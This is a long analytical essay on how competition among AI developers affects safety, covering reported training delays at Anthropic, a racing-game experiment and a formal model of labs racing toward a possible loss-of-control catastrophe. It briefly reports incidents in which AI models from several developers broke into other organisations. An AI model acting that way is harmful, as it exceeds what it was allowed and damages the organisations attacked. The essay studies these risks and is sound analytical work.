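Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic stopped releasing models as well as delaying training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but notes that it had continued to release models in recent months. WPXI and Daily Sabah mention only the delay in training.

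Anthropic's critics object that it helped create the pressure it is now resisting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that when people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies adopt it so that they can recruit too. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and that the practices aren't good enough to make up for the speed.

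### Other reasons for slowing down

A company may slow down for reasons unrelated to resisting pressure from its rivals, most obviously fear after an accident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Google's models had done so in May, but the company disclosed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

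These incidents raised the developers' estimates of two terms in the shortcut rule, the probability of harm and its size. A developer can therefore slow down even as pressure from its rivals grows, if the harm it expects to bear grows more. OpenAI's August and September pauses fit this explanation well, because each followed an incident involving OpenAI's own models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay, but in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

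Developers may also be preparing for regulation. Amodei proposed principles for a federal law in the same essay as the delay, and presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following them. A company that already follows a rule loses little when the rule becomes compulsory. But American developers did not have to fear a strict federal law in the near future. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and the companies then signed a voluntary accord.

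Anthropic's public offering could have encouraged or discouraged restraint. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out in September that the company was calling for restraint while preparing to sell shares, and Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was marketing. A reputation for safety might well attract investors. But Anthropic announced the November delay eleven days after its shares began trading, too late to raise the offer price. By then it also had the money from the sale and could better afford to wait.

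Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't consider the delay a disaster, because Anthropic also announced a new result in cryptography that day and its prospectus had already mentioned a postponed training run.

Some critics think AI companies call for rules to protect their own position. In October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judging that the company's leaders sincerely feared the technology. In 2026 China's *Global Times* similarly described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

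A proposal to slow AI development can be sincere and still benefit the person who makes it. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Self-interest could easily explain that part of his plan, but it does not explain the six-week delay well, because Anthropic delayed alone and its rivals could take advantage.

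Anthropic, at least, was in a position to be cautious. In late September, Zvi thought it had a clear lead in the most capable models and urged it to hold back its next big release. Researchers can also study in a laboratory whether leaders take fewer risks than followers.

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an online game in which pairs of strangers ran rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They played at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round,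 and more if they chose unsafe development.

Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. That chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round, and half as high for one who had chosen it half the time. The table shows the expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

| Maximum chance of losing everything | Each player, if both are always safe | Each player, if both are always unsafe | A player who is unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
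|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum is 60 or 90 percent, two players who are always safe do far better than two who are always unsafe. But a player who makes just one unsafe choice takes the whole prize from a rival who makes none. The game is therefore winner-take-all, with very high contest sensitivity. It resembles a race to AGI much more than an ordinary model release, in which the runner-up keeps most of its revenue.

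The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. They predicted that players would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect these choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later, so its members also played at a different time from the others.

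The researchers found the result in the paper's title by exploring the data after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of that player choosing unsafe development. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, though this could be chance. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so the effect of position is hard to isolate.

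The rules may have produced part of the effect. Only a winner could lose everything, so an unsafe choice could hurt a player who was behind only if it helped that player win. A company close to bankruptcy is in a similar position, but a healthy company that trails by a month is not, because its model can cause an expensive accident whether or not it takes the lead.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't isolate the effect of competition. Tiokhin and Derex's guessing game and Hill and Stein's survey did compare people with and without competitors, but they measured attention to accuracy rather than safety.

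A game with a £2 prize can show how people respond to a particular set of rules, including whether they copy a rival's risks, but not how often a company would do the same. A company's decisions involve managers, lawyers and a board, and it may be competing for billions of pounds. Its decisions may also harm strangers, while a setback in the game affected only the player who suffered it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more desperate, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

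In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. The models behaved so differently from one another that adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some recalled the rules well but failed to keep track of the race or calculate their expected winnings, so their choices don't reliably indicate what people or companies would do.

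### How to measure what competition does to safety work

AI developers have no counterpart to the Protein Data Bank, which let Hill and Stein measure the effect of competition on protein structures. They publish reports on many of their models, but each company chooses its own tests and need not mention the ones it dropped. As a result, nobody has measured how much competition reduces safety work. The known cases can't show this, because outsiders mostly hear about unusual events, not about a company that quietly cut a test or delayed a release by a month.

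To fill the gap, developers would need to record several things about every new model:

- the dates when they finished training it, first used it internally and released it
- the safety tests they planned before seeing any results, the tests they completed, and the time testers had
- its scores when an independent body ran the same tests on every company's models
- any dangers that came to light after its release, and when

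The list of planned tests would show which tests a company dropped. The independent scores would help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's testing time. If automation had made the tests faster without making them worse, a model tested for a short period should score as well as one tested for a long period.

Researchers would also need a source of pressure that doesn't depend on how careful a company already is, such as a rival's surprise release. They could compare the models a company was testing at that moment with the models it tested in quieter months. They could also compare commercial models with those that developers build for research and never intend to sell. The research models would serve the same purpose as the structural-genomics groups, whose members had less to gain from publishing first.

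Even with perfect records, researchers would have few models to study. Hill and Stein found a gap in quality of about half a standard deviation between projects by the same scientist. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size, researchers would need about 63 models that companies tested under pressure and 63 that they tested without it. If five companies each released six important models a year, collecting them would take just over four years. In practice it would take longer, because models from the same company tend to be alike. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would require nearly 800 models, or about 26 years of releases.

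Outside evaluators have begun working at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. They could start keeping these records now, since they could see which tests a company planned before the deadline approached. Developers would probably object that publishing the dates would reveal their plans to rivals, but an independent body could keep the records secret for a year, as the Protein Data Bank can with unpublished structures.

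## What does a formal model show when the differences are combined?

Until evaluators have gathered such records, nobody can measure the combined effect of the size of the prize, the number of rivals and the sharing of harm on a developer's behavior. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has calculated how AI labs would respond under stated assumptions. With different numbers, his formula can also describe two teams of biologists racing to publish the same protein structure.

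### A race to superhuman research

The race in Gan's model spans what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each lab fixes the share for capability research at the start.

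Hurrying can lead to a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, that would wipe out every lab's business no matter which lab caused it. Gan adds up each month's risk into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so H = 0.12 means a probability of about 11 percent, and H = 1.39 means 75 percent.

More capable models are more dangerous, but labs also learn about safety over time. In the formal model, a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the hazard at every later stage. Labs moving at full speed cross the second half of the capability scale in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff, and three quarters of the hazard comes from that half. A slower lab knows more about safety when it gets there, but it also spends more time running each dangerous model. If labs learned nothing about safety along the way, slowing down would only add danger.

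Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-month lead raises the odds by 8 percent and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals tied with each other would win 55 percent of the time.

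### What a month of delay costs a lab

The formula for when a lab will accept a delay uses these symbols:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a reward is worth to a lab for each month it waits.
- Π is the prize, which only the winner gets.
- B is the value of the business that each lab keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe.
- π is the prize share, the part of the labs' total reward that depends on who wins. It equals Π / (Π + NB).
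- V is the value of a month, meaning how much the cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer.

A racing lab accepts another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. His main case has three labs, an r of 0.25 percent a month, and a prize worth three times B. If B is 1, the prize share is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 3, so it expects 1 from the prize and 1 from its business, or 2 in total.

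If one lab takes an extra month while its two rivals don't, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. That lowers its expected payoff of 2 by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Waiting reduces the payoff by another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The delay removes only a third of V, because the rivals continue as before. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

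A common rule that made all three labs take the extra month would remove all of V without changing any lab's chance of winning. The only loss would be the 0.25 percent from waiting. For a lab racing without the rule, the benefit needed to justify waiting is 33 times as large. If the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the month under a common rule. A lab deciding alone would refuse to wait unless the same delay by every lab would cut the chance to about 73 percent.

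This is the shortcut rule in another form. The lab's private gain from saving a month, g, is 2.75 percent of what it expects to earn. It bears one third of the harm that its speed does to the labs, so s is 1/3, and the hurdle is g / s. A fourth lab would lower g slightly, to about 2.66 percent, because each lab would expect less from the prize. But s would fall to 1/4, so the hurdle would rise to 10.6 percent.

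### The race with and without its causes

The table shows Gan's calculations for the whole takeoff period. Labs can't put more than 95 percent of their computing into capability research, because the other 5 percent goes to safety.

| Case | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
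| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs race with κ doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing one of the three labs reduces the danger about as much as halving κ. The effect of the number of labs depends partly on Gan's assumption that extra labs don't add to the industry's total hazard if every lab's research share stays the same. When he assumes instead that each lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates.

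The common rule works so well only because the labs almost stop capability research for years. They still reach the end because Gan assumes that their computing doubles every six months whatever they do, which multiplies it nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. It's hard to see who would pay for that growth, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and would struggle to finance new data centres without them. The version that adds at most a year is more believable, but it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

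Gan also separates the effect of the contest from the effect of shared harm. The table below gives the chance of catastrophe for each combination.

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed doesn't affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the harm its speed adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of that harm | 33% | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of that gap. But if labs first had to count all the harm, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large. Gan's average over the two orders, 65 percent, is a fairer measure of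 the contest's importance than 91 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so Gan had to assume most of his inputs. He took four from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026: three leading companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed, and a 40 percent chance if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain.

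Gan used the 40 percent figure to work out how much labs learn about safety each month. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would reduce the risk by the same amount as the assessors would. The AI Futures Project made no such claim about a pause, but the benefit of every delay in the model depends on his assumption.

He didn't measure κ either. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, then found the κ that would make them choose to. The first row of the results is therefore an input, and the model can't be evidence that AI companies face so strong a contest. It does show that impatience and shared harm alone would not make labs race that fast when the danger is so great. Together they produce a hurdle of 0.75 percent, and racing that fast requires a hurdle of 8.3 percent.

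If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were only 25 percent, delay would add less safety, so a weaker contest would be enough to make labs race at the same speed. The hurdle would need to be only 1.7 percent, and κ, by Gan's formula, only about 0.01. The contest's average share of the gap would fall to 44 percent, so shared harm would account for more of the gap than the prize.

If the risk were below about 12 percent, the labs would race at least that fast even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. He thinks the figure for his model should be higher, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Still, managers who believed the survey figures would hurry even without competition.

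### What would slow the labs down

In Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule for all three labs would. If that lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. By the model's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

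The rivals slow down because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But if the prize were small compared with the business that every lab keeps, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up.

A short delay has a much smaller effect. At Gan's value of κ, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would reduce the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched labs from 33 to 31 percent. Amodei called that delay very substantial, which suggests that he thinks the contest is more sensitive to delay than this, or that he had reason to emphasise the sacrifice.

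In the model, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward. A lab that contributed one third of the research would get one third of the benefit of finishing sooner and bear one third of the added hazard, so it would weigh the two the same way the whole industry does. The hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent.

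Gan's result requires labs to share each finding as they make it, whereas scientists usually publish only once they have a finished result to claim. He points out that a lab could publish late, keep some research private, or help foreign rivals. His model also assumes a fixed number of labs, although full publication would make it much easier for new labs to enter the race.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weaker agreement. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and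 adds no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit how much computing the labs put into capability research. A lab that signs it still gains as much as before from saving a month. The audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but the labs in his model respond to greater safety by speeding up. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking all the computing they now use to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

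A fall from 75 to 54 percent would still be worthwhile, and it is slightly larger than the fall one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, let alone five times as much. However, the formal model leaves out the possibility that an auditor might discover a dangerous AI model and persuade the board to withhold it. Gan's claim that the accord leaves the reward for speed in place is better supported than Gan's estimate of what its audits could achieve.

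### Two labs compared with two teams of biologists

Gan doesn't apply his formula to science, so the comparison that follows is only an illustration. It uses the simplest priority race, between two teams working on the same protein, and sets the winner's credit at 1.

Hill and Stein measured a 21 percent loss of citations for the losing team. If the winner's payoff is set to 1, both teams get at least 0.79 (B), and the winner gets another 0.21 (Π). With the 59 percent loss that biologists expect, B is 0.41 and Π is 0.59. In Gan's model, the losing lab gets B and the winner gets B plus a prize of 3B, so the loser gets 75 percent less than the winner.

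| Two-competitor race | Runner-up's loss | Prize share (π) | Hurdle if κ is 0.075 | κ needed for a 5.0% hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs in Gan's model | 75% | 0.60 | 5.0% | 0.075 |
| Biologists, measured loss | 21% | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.38 |
| Biologists, expected loss | 59% | 0.42 | 3.6% | 0.11 |

For example, the measured loss gives a prize share of 0.21 / (0.21 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.12. With r at 0.25 percent, the hurdle is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.12 = 1.4 percent. If a month's head start were equally useful in both races, the labs would be under more pressure than the biologists. But people act on what they expect to lose, so 3.6 percent, nearly three quarters of the AI figure, is probably the better guide to how biologists behave.

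A month's head start may well be worth more in science. With the measured loss, the biologists' hurdle reaches 5.0 percent when κ is about 0.38, which means that a month's lead multiplies a team's odds of winning by about 1.5 and raises its chance from 50 to 59 percent. With the loss biologists expect, the hurdle reaches 5.0 percent if a month's lead raises that chance to only 53 percent.

Near the end of a project, a month probably matters more than that. Publication usually follows a deposit by two to six months. If every wait in that range were equally likely, a team that deposited a month before its rival would publish first 72 percent of the time, and a team with a week's lead would do so 56 percent of the time. An early lead is less secure. Leiden, for example, lost after a seven-month head start.

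But winning by a few days brings little advantage. Gan's formula gives the winner the whole prize however close the finish, while in Hill and Stein's data a runner-up one month behind loses nothing and one eight months behind loses about half of a winner's citations. The loss therefore grows by roughly 7 percent of a winner's citations a month, and a team with an even chance of losing would expect a month's delay to reduce its citations by about half that, or 3.5 percent. With the measured prize, the formula gives the same expected loss if κ is about 0.7.

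That estimate is probably too high, because many races are closer than a month and teams with less promising papers may take longer to publish them. Even half of it would nearly match the 0.38 that the biologists need. Science therefore seems to have a smaller prize but a sharper contest, and these differences could roughly cancel out.

The AI estimates are no more certain. If a full-speed takeoff carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and κ were about 0.01, the hurdle for two labs would be only 1.1 percent. The biologists' hurdle would be the same at a κ of about 0.05. Gan's model also awards the prize to whoever leads at the end of a takeoff, so it describes a race to AGI better than a race to release an ordinary model. If the runner-up in an ordinary release lost 10 percent of what the winner gained, the hurdle at a κ of 0.075 would be 0.9 percent, lower than for the biologists.

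Other features of the formula fit science badly. Citations aren't income, and a scientist with a secure salary has less at stake than citations alone would indicate. If each biologist also had a salary worth as much as the winner's credit, the hurdle calculated from the measured loss would fall from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. The formula also treats a rival as certain, though most protein projects have no recorded rival. For a team that knew it was alone, the hurdle would be only the 0.25 percent that comes from waiting.

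Most importantly, one team's wrong paper doesn't ruin the other team. Gan's formula doubles the hurdle for two competitors because each ignores the half of the harm that falls on the other. If a biologist bore the whole loss from her own mistakes, her hurdle would be half as high, about 0.7 percent with the measured loss and 1.8 percent with the expected loss. To raise the measured case to the labs' 5.0 percent, κ would have to be about 0.8, which means a month's lead would more than double her odds. A sharp contest can make up for a small prize in science, but it would have to be very sharp to also make up for the lack of a shared catastrophe.

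The formula also does not directly cover skipped safety tests. Gan fixes the labs' safety effort in advance, so they can take more risk only by moving computing from customers to capability research. A real developer can also save time by cutting a test short, as OpenAI's testers said the company had done. If Gan's labs could choose their safety effort, they would increase it, because in the model serving customers earns them nothing, while safety research at least protects the prize. Real companies need customer revenue to pay for computing, so they might well choose differently.
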